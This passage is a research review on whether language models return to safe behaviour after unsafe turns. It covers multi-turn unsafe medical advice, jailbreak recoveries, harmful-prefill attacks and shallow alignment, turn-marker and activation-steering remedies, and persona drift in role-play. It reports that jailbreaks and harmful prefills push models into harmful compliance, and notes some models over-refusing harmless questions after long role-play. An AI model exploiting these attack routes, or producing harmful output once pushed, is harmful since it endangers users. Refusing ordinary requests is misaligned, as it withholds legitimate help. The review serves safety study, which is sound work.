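The next step, from the second reply to the third, looks quite different. The published counts show that 74.2% of unsafe replies were followed by another unsafe reply, and 77.5% of safe replies by another safe one. Of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at the second reply, 495 returned to safe at the third. Unsafe behaviour had become easier to leave, which we wouldn't expect if it were a trap.

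The follow-up questions probably explain much of the change. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% to 63.0% at the second turn and then fell to 53.1%, so the first follow-ups seem to have been especially likely to draw out unsafe advice. Among conversations that began safely, the share that became unsafe at the second turn ranged from 21.5% to 79.9%, depending on the type of follow-up. A transition matrix doesn't separate the effect of the previous reply from the effect of the new question.

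The average also hides large differences between models. These percentages, calculated from the published counts, are for the step from the second reply to the third:

| Model | Safe replies followed by safe | Unsafe replies followed by unsafe | Unsafe replies followed by safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 94% | 35% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 43% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86% | 59% | 33% |
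| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 74% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 55% | 73% | 16% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 39% | 80% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51% | 92% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 88% | 9% |

Safe behaviour persisted more than unsafe behaviour in the first three models, and less in the other five. If the way stories work made bad characters hard to leave, we would expect a similar pattern in all eight, since they were presumably trained on much the same stories. Differences in training are an easier explanation, since they made unsafe answers to these questions more common in some models than in others.

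Conversations were also less likely to return to safe replies after a longer unsafe run. After one unsafe reply that followed a safe one, 25.9% returned to safe at the next turn, compared with 9.1% after two unsafe replies in a row. The difference went the same way in all eight models, so it doesn't just reflect some models being less safe than others. The Bayesian account predicts this pattern, but it could also arise if some of the 500 scenarios were more likely to produce unsafe advice at every turn.

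The counts also allow a rough test of Nardo's idea that good behaviour after a bad line may be a pretence. If it usually were a pretence, conversations that had returned to safe replies should turn unsafe much more often than those that had been safe all along. At the third reply, 12 of the 81 conversations that had gone from unsafe to safe (15%) became unsafe again, compared with 131 of the 1,092 that had started with two safe replies (12%).

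Most of the 81 recovered conversations came from Grok and the two Claude models, which were safer in general, so a fairer comparison uses only those three models. Among their conversations, 4 of the 62 that had recovered (6%) turned unsafe again on the next turn, compared with 32 of the 731 that had been safe throughout (4%). Recovered conversations were also more likely to get a reply in between safe and unsafe. The numbers are small and cover only one further turn, but they give little support to the idea that the apparent recovery was usually faked.

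The user in these conversations never gave up the plan, so the study measures whether a model returns to safe advice under continued pressure. The unsafe advice may have come from an assistant trying too hard to be useful rather than from a hostile persona.

### Jailbreaks that ended

Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, asked directly whether a model recovers after a jailbreak. In a two-hour exercise, 48 master's students tried to get harmful output from Minerva-7B, a small model trained largely on Italian text. The researchers kept 597 of the resulting conversations. They used Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to label each turn, and counted a recovery whenever a safe reply followed an unsafe one. They did this with two versions of Llama Guard:

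| Measure | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an unsafe reply | 202 | 193 |
| Of these, conversations with a recovery | 87 (43%) | 66 (34%) |
| Conversations with more than one recovery | 19 | 5 |
| Average length of an unsafe episode, in turns | 1.63 | 2.14 |
| Average length of a recovery, in turns | 3.69 | 2.34 |

The last two rows cover only conversations in which the model recovered. Unsafe episodes in those conversations lasted about two turns. Some recoveries were temporary, since a conversation with two recoveries must have become unsafe again between them.

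Taken at face value, these figures would be strong evidence against an absorbing state. But the students usually moved on to another task once they had succeeded, so many conversations ended while the model was still being unsafe. Some of those models might have recovered if the conversation had continued, so the percentages could be too low. On the other hand, the average length of two turns is probably too short, because it leaves out every episode that hadn't ended when the student stopped.

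The labels are a bigger concern because mistakes by the classifier can easily create false recoveries. If a model gives five unsafe replies in a row and the classifier labels the third safe, the data will show two short episodes with a recovery between them. The smaller classifier agreed with the organisers' judgements for 77% of conversations and the larger one for 70%. Some of the disagreement arose because the organisers judged whether a whole attack had succeeded, while Llama Guard judged individual turns.

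The measured length of hateful episodes depends heavily on the classifier. Of the five kinds of harm with enough data to compare, these episodes were the shortest under the smaller classifier, at 1.25 turns, and the longest under the larger one, at 2.63.

A safe reply to a harmless message is weaker evidence of recovery than a safe reply to another attack. Sorokoletova and colleagues distinguish the two cases but don't report how often each occurred. The exercise shows little more than that one small model often gave safe replies after unsafe ones.

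### Fifty replies under pressure

Most studies of jailbreaks stop once the attack has worked, but Salmani and Lewis (2026) continued the conversations past that point in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They tested three open models, with a second copy of each model playing a persistent user who pursued one of two harmful aims. They ran 2,500 conversations for each combination of model and aim, and the tested model gave 51 replies in each conversation. Llama Guard labelled these replies too.

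Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe. That share had fallen to between 38% and 61% by the sixth reply in a separate set of short conversations, and to between 15% and 44% by the last reply of the long conversations. The models still gave some safe replies after a great deal of pressure.

If the unsafe state were absorbing, fewer conversations would probably have been safe at the end. For GPT-OSS-20B and the first aim, the share of safe replies fell from 90% to 46% over the first five steps. If no conversation ever returned to the safe state, about 13% of the remaining safe conversations were lost at each step. At that rate, only about 0.1% would be safe after 45 more steps, but 28% were.

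Either some conversations returned to safe replies, or some resisted much better than others from the start. The published averages are consistent with both possibilities. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to count the transitions within each conversation, as Jamil and Schmitt did.

Salmani and Lewis also found that the simulated user's messages tended to become milder as the conversations went on. After about the twentieth exchange, the classifier judged around half or more of them safe for much of the remaining conversation. The model's replies did not become safer in response, as they should have if only the latest message mattered.

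We would expect this if a model's own words are stronger evidence about its character than the user's tone. But Salmani and Lewis point out that a mild message can still pursue a harmful aim that earlier messages made clear. The model may have been responding to the same request in politer words. We can't tell from their experiment what would have happened if the user had dropped the aim altogether.

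### Whether one harmful answer leads to others

A model that has become a harmful character should help with all sorts of harmful requests, while one that is only continuing a task should mostly help with more of the same. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested older models and reports average compliance with later requests of about 53–65% when they were related to the first and 20–29% when they weren't. But the researchers asked the related requests only after a successful first attack, and the unrelated ones whether or not it had succeeded. That difference could account for a good part of the gap, so the result only hints that jailbroken models are continuing a task more than acting as a harmful character.

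In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) had already tested more directly whether harmful answers lead to more harmful answers. They filled the context with multiple-choice questions and answers, varying how many of the answers were harmful, and then asked new questions. Because they inserted the earlier answers themselves, the results don't depend on which questions a model happened to answer badly.

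The harmfulness of davinci, an early OpenAI model, rose and fell with the harmfulness of the answers in its context. Ward and colleagues call such a trait reflective. GPT-4's harmfulness stayed about the same whatever those answers were, which they call stationary. But GPT-4 was the only model whose answers became less truthful after a long series of untruthful ones, possibly because it was the only one capable enough to pick up the pattern.

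## Returning to safety within a single reply

Recovery is hardest when a reply turns harmful partway through. In the studies of later turns, the user sent a new message before each reply, so a return to good behaviour could have come from an easier question. Within a single reply, the model receives no new message and has to continue directly from harmful text that appears under the Assistant's own name.

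If Nardo is right, harmful text in a reply rules out the luigi, so the reply should stay harmful to the end. The Bayesian account also predicts that the reply will usually stay harmful, because the model's own text keeps adding evidence for the harmful character. The accounts disagree about what happens when something in the context is evidence against that character.

Researchers usually place harmful text at the start of a model's reply rather than waiting for the model to go wrong by itself. They then let it continue and count how often it refuses. This lets them control the amount of harmful text, but the model didn't write that text.

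### Safety training that acted on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama and Gemma chat models with their base versions. On harmful replies, the chat and base models' predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. Safety training had mainly changed how replies began, which Qi and colleagues called shallow safety alignment.

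The problem is easy to see if we split up the probability of a harmful reply:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful first word) × P(harmful rest, given that first word)

Training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking the first factor alone. The model then does well in ordinary tests because it almost never writes the first word. If that word appears anyway, little prevents the rest from following.

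Llama-2-7B-Chat almost always refused the test requests when asked directly. When its reply already contained five harmful tokens, it gave harmful output 42.1% of the time, and with 40 harmful tokens the rate rose to 57.0%. So even after 40 harmful tokens, 43% of replies did not end up harmful. Some of those may have been useless rather than proper refusals, since the judge only decided whether the output was harmful.

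Safe openings also tended to keep the rest of the reply safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B, with no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. When its reply began with a stock refusal phrase, the figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The comparison with the chat model is loose, but these results don't suggest that harmful openings affect the rest of a reply more strongly than safe ones.

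Qi and colleagues give two reasons why training left this gap. First, developers train models on example replies, and people don't naturally write examples that start helping with a crime and then refuse. Second, in reinforcement learning, the model gets rewards and penalties for replies it writes itself. Once those replies nearly always begin with a refusal, the model hardly ever gets a penalty for what it would do after a bad start.

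*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that two base models gave to each next token. The probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off, for both refusals and harmful answers. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor, so it learns little from the later words of a refusal. They also found that harmful text can turn a refusal already under way into a harmful answer, so refusing isn't permanent either.

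If these reasons are right, a model stays harmful mostly because it hasn't been trained to return to safety partway through a reply, and such training should help. None of the reasons involves villains or the structure of stories.

### Teaching a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues tested this with 256 "safety recovery examples", in which a reply begins harmfully, breaks off and refuses. They mixed these with ordinary harmless examples and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat a little further. The model then continued harmful replies 3–5% of the time, down from 42–57%, while its score on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. This fits what Nardo's commenter guessed, that examples of assistants would matter more than the plots of novels.

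Practice at recovering from bad openings only partly carries over to harmful text later in a reply. Lyu and colleagues compared three kinds of further training for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model continued harmful text that appeared later in a reply 77–86% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 18–34% of the time after practice at recovering from bad openings. The rate was 3–6% after practice at recovering from random points in the reply, which suggests that the model recovers most reliably where it has practised.

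It is hard to say how far this has changed the models people use. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this rather than a new survey of models. In the defence it proposes, the model writes an assessment of the request and a decision before the reply. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, so the model still makes most of the choice in one part of the text.

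### A marker that opens a new turn

Chat software presents a conversation to the model as one long text, with markers that show whose turn it is. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply. The harmful text stayed in the context, but the model was now at the start of what looked like a new turn.

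The tests covered open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On one standard set of harmful requests, 25 tokens of harmful text cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in models including gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more robust, but its refusal rate still fell below 25% after 100 tokens. With the marker, it refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens.

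For Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues compared several remedies on four sets of requests, each time after 500 tokens of harmful text:

| Remedy | Harmful replies stopped, lowest of the four sets | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Training on recovery examples | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| The marker | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| A question asking whether the last response was harmful | 95.0% | 99.2% |
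| A classifier that reads activations at the marker | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Only the first three rows measure refusals. In the fourth, the model judges its own reply, and in the last, a separate program judges the reply from the model's activations.

The marker may act as evidence about who is speaking. In post-training, the words after it were nearly always the Assistant's, so its appearance makes the Assistant a much more likely author of the next line. On the Bayesian account, evidence that strong could outweigh 500 tokens of harmful text. A simpler explanation is that the marker puts the model back at the start of a reply, where shallow training taught it to refuse. The refusal rates fit both explanations. On either one, the model could still refuse with the harmful text in its context, which is hard to reconcile with the luigi having vanished.

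The marker didn't make the model refuse everything. On seven standard benchmarks of harmless questions, Gemma wrongly refused at most 0.6% of the time. A simple classifier using the model's activations at the marker could also tell harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. The two kinds became easier to separate as the reply got longer, so additional harmful text didn't wear away the model's ability to recognise harm.

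The model still gets a good deal of help in recovering, because software has to insert the marker. The reply also ends once a refusal appears, so we don't learn how the model would have behaved afterwards. The remedy worked less well in models with weaker safety training, such as DeepSeek's, though the classifier stayed close to 100% for them.

Learned recovery can also be fragile. Zhang and colleagues took a version of Gemma trained on recovery examples and trained it for 50 more steps on ordinary, harmless instructions. Its refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens fell from 90% to 10%.

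### Words the model didn't write

The harmful text in these tests came from another source, so a model might recover only because it treats the words as somebody else's. That would be weak evidence that it could recover from a persona it had adopted on its own.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with questions of taste, such as whether a model prefers independent or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn, and checked whether it returned to its own view.

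When researchers inserted words into Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning, the model moved away from them in 48.6% of cases. In about half of those cases, it didn't identify the words as inserted when asked afterwards. It moved away from them less often when the researchers put them at the start of its answer instead.

All eight models were much more likely to depart from inserted words that opposed their usual preference than from words that agreed with it, so they were returning to their own view, not just rejecting unfamiliar text. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much better at spotting it, but had little consistent effect on how often they returned to their usual preference. Recognising foreign text therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason they return.

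These results are good evidence of recovery, because nobody inserted a marker or trained the models for the test. But a preference for blockbuster games is a very mild departure from the Assistant, and it doesn't suggest a hostile character. Answering the objection more directly requires testing whether a model can recover after writing harmful text itself.

### Recovery from a model's own unsafe reasoning

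Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a safe answer can follow unsafe reasoning. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the recovery rate as the share of responses with unsafe reasoning that still end in a safe answer. A separate guard model classifies the reasoning as safe or unsafe. The paper comes from a different group from the one behind the marker.

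They also ran a more controlled test. They collected unsafe reasoning that the models themselves had produced, kept either its opening or all of it, and let the model finish. These are the percentages of safe endings for three small open models, before and after the training described below:

| Model | Untrained, after 50 tokens | Untrained, after the full reasoning | Trained, after 50 tokens | Trained, after the full reasoning |
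|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 13.7 | 8.4 | 74.8 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.9 | 13.0 | 82.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.5 | 2.8 | 87.7 | 81.1 |

The untrained models come close to what Nardo predicted. Across all the lengths tested, they ended safely only 3% to 18% of the time. Even those rates may slightly overstate recovery, because in a check against GPT-4o, about 6% of the reasoning that the guard model had flagged as unsafe wasn't, and a safe answer after such reasoning isn't a recovery.

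However, the request that first led the model toward an unsafe answer was still in the context, and the researchers had selected cases in which it had already worked. A low rate of safe endings could therefore reflect the continuing influence of that request as much as the influence of the model's own reasoning. To separate the two, researchers would need to give the model the same reasoning after a less manipulative version of the request.

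The training uses the model's own failures. While the model practises, the guard checks its reasoning token by token. When the reasoning becomes unsafe, software cuts it off at that point and stores it. The model later has to continue from the stored text, and it earns a reward if it gives a safe answer to a harmful request or a helpful answer to a harmless one. The training includes no example recoveries, so the model tries different continuations, and those that earn the reward are reinforced.

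Only part of the improvement came from practising recovery. *Self-ReSET* compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the same rewards but always started from the beginning. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised safe endings after the full reasoning from 2.8% to 40.6%, and practice on the model's own failures raised them to 81.1%. Training instead on a fixed set of unsafe openings gave 40.6%, the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. For the Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, ordinary reinforcement learning raised safe endings only from 8.4% to 11.5%.

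The amount of bad text mattered for some of the trained models. In the same distilled Qwen model, safe endings fell from 74.8% after 50 tokens of unsafe reasoning to 39.7% after all of it, as we would expect if each unsafe sentence added evidence for the bad persona. The rate for Qwen3-8B hardly changed. As with the medical advice, training is the easier explanation for the difference between models.

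The trained models did worst when the unsafe reasoning looked harmless, because they can't turn back from something they don't recognise as wrong. In a test where the harmful purpose entered the reasoning gradually, the two distilled models never ended safely before training, and did so 23.5% and 37% of the time after it. All three trained models still answered at least 96% of a set of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, so the training didn't work by making them refuse everything.

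### Whether refusal is lost or only outweighed

Most of these returns required intervening software or special training, so it is unclear how the harmful text affects a model without that help. The text might make refusal impossible for the rest of the reply, or only less likely than continuing.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested this inside two small open models. Kwon recorded the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B early in its replies, both when it refused harmful requests and when an agreeable opening had led it to comply. The average difference between the two is a pattern of activity that goes with refusing. Kwon then added this pattern to the model's activations while it was complying with 100 new requests.

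The refusal pattern raised refusals in Qwen from about 0% to 74%. A random pattern of the same strength produced none, so disturbing the network wasn't enough to restore refusal. In Phi-3-mini, a model from another family, the refusal pattern restored refusal in 69% of cases and the random one in 2%. Qwen's refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%.

The agreeable opening stayed in the context throughout, so the same text that had led to a harmful answer could also lead to a refusal. Adding the pattern over the first half of the reply worked about as well as adding it over the whole reply, but adding it only at the first word restored 13% of refusals.

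Kwon's other experiments make it less likely that the good character was there all along, suppressed by the bad opening. One of them, taken alone, suggests that the opening was suppressing a refusal mechanism. When Kwon blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the opening, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when Kwon blocked an equal amount of attention to other text.

But the same block also worked in the base version of the model, which had no safety training and so no refusing character to release. The block cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the equal block elsewhere left it at 64%. A larger base model, with 7 billion parameters, gave similar results. The opening therefore seems to influence the rest of the reply mostly because language models ordinarily tend to continue what they have started.

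Safety training did have some effect. When the block took probability away from the harmful continuation, the chat model moved about eight times as much of that probability to refusal words as the base model did. Kwon can't tell whether this is a suppressed mechanism becoming active again or what a chat model tends to write when its continuation is interrupted.

Another control favours the second possibility, at least in part. Replacing the network's whole internal state at the start of the reply with its average state for harmful requests restored refusal every time, but so did using its average state for harmless requests. Any large enough interruption seems to make the model respond to the request afresh. The marker in *Any-Depth Alignment* may work partly this way too, since a model that starts again will refuse a harmful request and answer a harmless one.

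## Assigned roles over long conversations

In the studies of jailbreaks and harmful openings, somebody pushed the model towards bad behaviour. Role-play allows a gentler test, in which a developer asks a model to be a vampire or a tutor, a user talks to it for a long time, and nobody tries to change the character.

If Nardo is right, well-behaved characters should eventually turn into their opposites, and villains should stay villains. On the Bayesian account, a role should hold steady on average as long as the model alone supplies the text. If the real attractor is the Assistant, as a rival view holds, every assigned role should wear off, good or bad.

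### A hundred rounds in character

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters in conversations of just over 100 rounds. The characters included Michael Scott, the manager from *The Office*, and villains such as Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* and HAL 9000, the spaceship computer that tries to kill its crew. A system prompt, which stayed in the context throughout, described the character and told the model never to reveal that it was an AI.

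Half the conversations were interviews, with questions about the character's childhood or favourite food. In the other half, the user wanted ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 5 on how well it fit the character's background, matched the character's style, and avoided slips such as mentioning being a language model. The researchers also cut each conversation at ten points, asked a set of test questions at each point, and compared the answers with those of the same model without a role.

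All three scores fell over time. When the user wanted ordinary help, the scores were significantly lower by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they were significantly lower only in the last rounds. Larger models kept more of the character, but even the largest lost some of it.

As the conversations went on, models playing a role answered more like they did without one. On a personality questionnaire, their answers moved away from the character's known traits and towards the traits the model showed without a role. A program that searched for word patterns distinguishing answers given in a role from answers given without one found 41% fewer by the final round.

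The safety results showed the same pattern. At the start, models in a role were more likely to comply with harmful requests than models without one. As the conversations continued, they refused more often, until their refusals matched or exceeded the usual rate. For example, when a user asked how to kill someone as painfully as possible, Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, at first described where to aim a blow, but refused outright after 102 rounds of interview.

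This is roughly the reverse of what Nardo predicted. Several of the character descriptions include a dark turn, and HAL's describes a reliable machine that becomes paranoid and murderous. If models followed such plots, harmful answers should become more common. However, these results are averages over eight characters, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues don't compare the villains with the others, so one of the villains could have become worse while most characters became safer.

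A model can apparently become more cautious than usual as it returns to normal. After long interviews, the models refused harmless questions more often than they would have without a role. Gemma, as the witch Mary Sibley, refused to explain how to stage a massacre for a television show, although it had answered the same question at the start.

### Manner fades while self-description stays

A model may act less like its assigned character because it has lost the role, or because it still has the role but expresses it less. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, separated these possibilities by measuring both the models' self-reports and how they came across to observers. They told seven models to play people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, or gave them no role. In each of 1,370 conversations, a model talked about a workday with a neutral partner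 for 18 turns. At three points, the model filled in a symptom questionnaire, and three of the seven models, acting as observers, rated the conversation so far. Both scales ran from 0 to 36.

| Assigned symptoms | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
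| No role | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The self-reports hardly changed, while the symptoms observers could see weakened. So the models hadn't lost the description, which was still in their context. Fraile Navarro found the opposite mismatch in the agent Paul, whose manner could seem normal again even though the model no longer answered as Paul.

The high and moderate roles both moved about 24% of the way back towards the model with no role. We would expect this from a steady pull towards default behaviour, because the more extreme role would lose more points but the same proportion. The pull was slow, with about three quarters of the difference remaining after 18 turns, and it varied between models. For the high-symptom role, the observers' rating fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and by 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

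Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also offer more ordinary explanations. The conversation may have drifted to topics where symptoms were less likely to show, the neutral partner gave the model little to react to, and the raters may have judged longer texts differently. The roles were about attention and organisation rather than good and bad character, so we can't tell from the study whether hostile roles fade faster than friendly ones.

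### Why a role might fade

An earlier explanation was that models attend less to their opening instructions as a conversation grows. In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds with different system prompts. One prompt might require the model to answer only in French, for example, and a program could measure how much of an answer was French. Across 200 random pairs, the models gradually stopped following their own prompts.

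To write each token, a model draws on the earlier tokens with different weights, called attention, which add up to one. In a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, Li and colleagues found that the system prompt's share of attention stayed roughly constant within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They acknowledge that this shows only that attention to the prompt and adherence to the persona decline together. But artificially raising attention to the prompt helped the model keep its persona, which is some evidence that attention matters.

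Luz de Araujo and colleagues controlled for the length of the text and still found that roles faded faster when users wanted ordinary help, so the content of the conversation must matter as well as attention. People ask assistants for shortbread recipes much more often than they ask characters such as vampires. On the Bayesian account, a request for a recipe is therefore slight evidence that an assistant is speaking, and a plain recipe in reply adds a little more.

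We also can't tell from fading attention what will replace the role. The models that Li and colleagues tested began to take on their partner's persona, which was visible in the partner's messages. That fits the idea that a model infers its character from nearby text, and it counts against the view that a model always returns to the Assistant persona. However, LLaMA 2 is an old model, and current ones have had far more training as assistants.

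### The Assistant as the attractor

The Assistant may be the attractor because post-training repeatedly rewarded that kind of character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) presents the view that, without a human partner, a model's character converges on whichever mode its training reinforced most. It also draws on an argument that developers never fully defined the Assistant, and that the model fills the gaps from other text in its training data. A model could therefore return to the Assistant and still behave differently from one conversation to the next.

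The log-odds arithmetic shows how this could work. In an example with invented numbers, a vampire starts at log odds of −4 against the Assistant and the system prompt adds 8, which gives the vampire log odds of +4, or a probability of 98%. If the prompt's influence halves, the probability falls to 50%, and if it halves again, to 12%. The Assistant's initial advantage doesn't fade, because it is in the weights. Replies in character would slow the decline by adding evidence for the vampire, which may be why roles lasted longer in the interviews. The arithmetic is the same for good and bad roles.

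*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gives more direct evidence about unfriendly roles. It studied DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models that were instructed to be sarcastic or cold. The sarcastic role became less adversarial over time, especially in DeepSeek and GPT, and the cold role became warmer in all three. Both roles moved towards the model's default behaviour, whereas a waluigi-like trap should have kept them unfriendly. Both assigned styles were unfriendly, so we can't tell whether a gushing or saintly role would have faded at the same speed.

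Models also drift away from the Assistant. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Replacing the history with a summary, as coding tools do when the context fills up, didn't reliably undo the drift. Inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the Assistant's usual tone. The exchange also affected models that had hardly drifted, so it seems to work as a general reset rather than a correction of the drift.

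If the Assistant is an attractor, it is a fairly shallow one. A long conversation can pull a model away from it, and a short reminder can bring the model back. Lu and colleagues also saw models return without a reminder in some writing conversations, where their activations started some distance from the Assistant and then moved closer.

### Whether drift settles down

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) argues that a fading role levels off partway rather than disappearing completely. In the main test, small open models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a goal and a personality. At every turn, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and GPT-4.1's, which they treated as a reference for staying on task.

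The divergence fluctuated but didn't keep growing. Dongre and colleagues also restated the goal at turns 4 and 7, which lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%. A judge model rated how well the replies fitted the customer's profile, goal and situation, and its ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. The ratings also rose in another set of figures in the paper, but from a much higher starting point, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A reminder can therefore strengthen an assigned role, as the short exchange in *ContextEcho* strengthened the Assistant.

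The claim that something pulls the model back to an equilibrium rests on a simple fit:

change in divergence by the next turn = a + b × current divergence

If b is negative, high divergence tends to fall and low divergence tends to rise, and the two balance at −a/b. These are the fitted values:

| Model | Reminders | b | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 0.6 |
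| Llama-3.1-70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative values as a restoring force, but pure noise would also produce them. If the divergence at each turn were drawn at random, independent of the last, an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and b would be −1. Four of the six values are close to −1. A slow pull like the one in *Stable Personas* would make b only slightly negative.

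The value of −2.44 is stranger, because it implies that a divergence 1 point above the equilibrium would be 1.44 points below it at the next turn and about 2.1 points above it at the turn after that, with the swings continuing to widen. Reminders also raised the estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-70B. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that drift stayed within bounds over a short conversation and that reminders usually help, but weak evidence for a restoring force. It also measured distance from GPT-4.1 rather than from any character, so a low score needn't indicate a return to the Assistant.

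### What a persona leaves behind in its answers

Removing the prompt that assigned a role may not remove the role completely, even though roles can wear off while the prompt is still in place. The answers a model gave in the role can still carry some of it, including answers that look meaningless.

*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Radmard, 2025) describes an experiment with Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.1 8B. A prompt told the model to be either well behaved or harmful in one area, such as medical or financial advice. After the model had answered some questions in that area, the researchers asked it nonsense questions, such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami. They recorded how strongly it leaned towards "yes" or "no" and chose the questions on which the two personas differed most.

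They then copied those questions and one-word answers into a new conversation, without the persona prompt or the advice. To test whether the persona carried over, they measured the probabilities the model gave to safe and harmful answers to real questions, and compared them with the probabilities it gave after the same nonsense questions with random answers. In most cases, the model shifted towards the persona that had supplied the answers. With Mistral this happened in every area tested, and harmful advice in one area affected the others. The results for Llama were less consistent.

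Both versions of the new conversation contained the same questions, so only the pattern of yes and no answers could have made the difference. Deleting a bad persona's prompt, and even its obviously bad replies, may therefore still leave some evidence of the persona in replies that look harmless.

The effect may be tiny in practice. Because the signal was weak, the researchers picked the most revealing questions and measured shifts in probability rather than harmful replies. Answers from the well-behaved persona usually carried over too, so the finding isn't specific to bad personas.

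In one variation, the researchers removed the harmful persona's prompt before asking the nonsense questions but left its dangerous advice in the conversation. Mistral's yes-or-no answers then had the opposite effect and made a later conversation safer. Radmard suggests that the model had taken on a "defensive" persona after seeing dangerous advice that nothing in the context explained. If so, earlier bad behaviour can push a model away from a bad persona, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction of one-way collapse. But Llama didn't show the same consistent reversal, so the effect may be specific to Mistral.

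### Models are worse at playing villains

Testing the asymmetry claim requires comparing good and bad roles. The largest such comparison, *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), measures how well models play each kind. It tested 18 model versions on 800 characters from novels, with 200 at each of four moral levels. Each model received a character profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A judge model deducted points for anything out of character. The score was 5 minus half the total deductions, minus a tenth of the largest deduction, plus 0.15 for each turn of dialogue.

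| Type of character | Average score | Share of the full collection of characters |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 | 23.6% |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 46.3% |
| Egoists | 2.71 | 27.5% |
| Villains | 2.62 | 2.6% |

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages the deceit and selfishness that villains need. They point out that Claude models, which are known for strong safety training, ranked much lower at playing villains than in general chat. Sonnet 4.5 came tenth and Opus 4.1 sixteenth, while GLM-4.6, from a Chinese developer, came first.

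Reluctance probably explains part of the result, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. The largest drop came between flawed heroes and egoists, where Grok 4 lost 0.56 points and Qwen3-Max 0.65, compared with 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.45 for Opus 4.1. If reluctance were the only cause, the Claude models should have lost the most.

The scores for individual traits also don't fit well with the idea that the model is merely reluctant to be bad. Such a model should find cruelty harder to play than loyalty, but among the villains, cruel characters had an average penalty of 3.33 and loyal ones had 3.74. This comparison is rough because only 23 villains were loyal and each character had several traits. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 turned two scheming monarchs into brawlers who shouted insults and made physical threats. The problem there was more a lack of subtlety than too much niceness,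 although Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training may penalise deception more heavily than open aggression.

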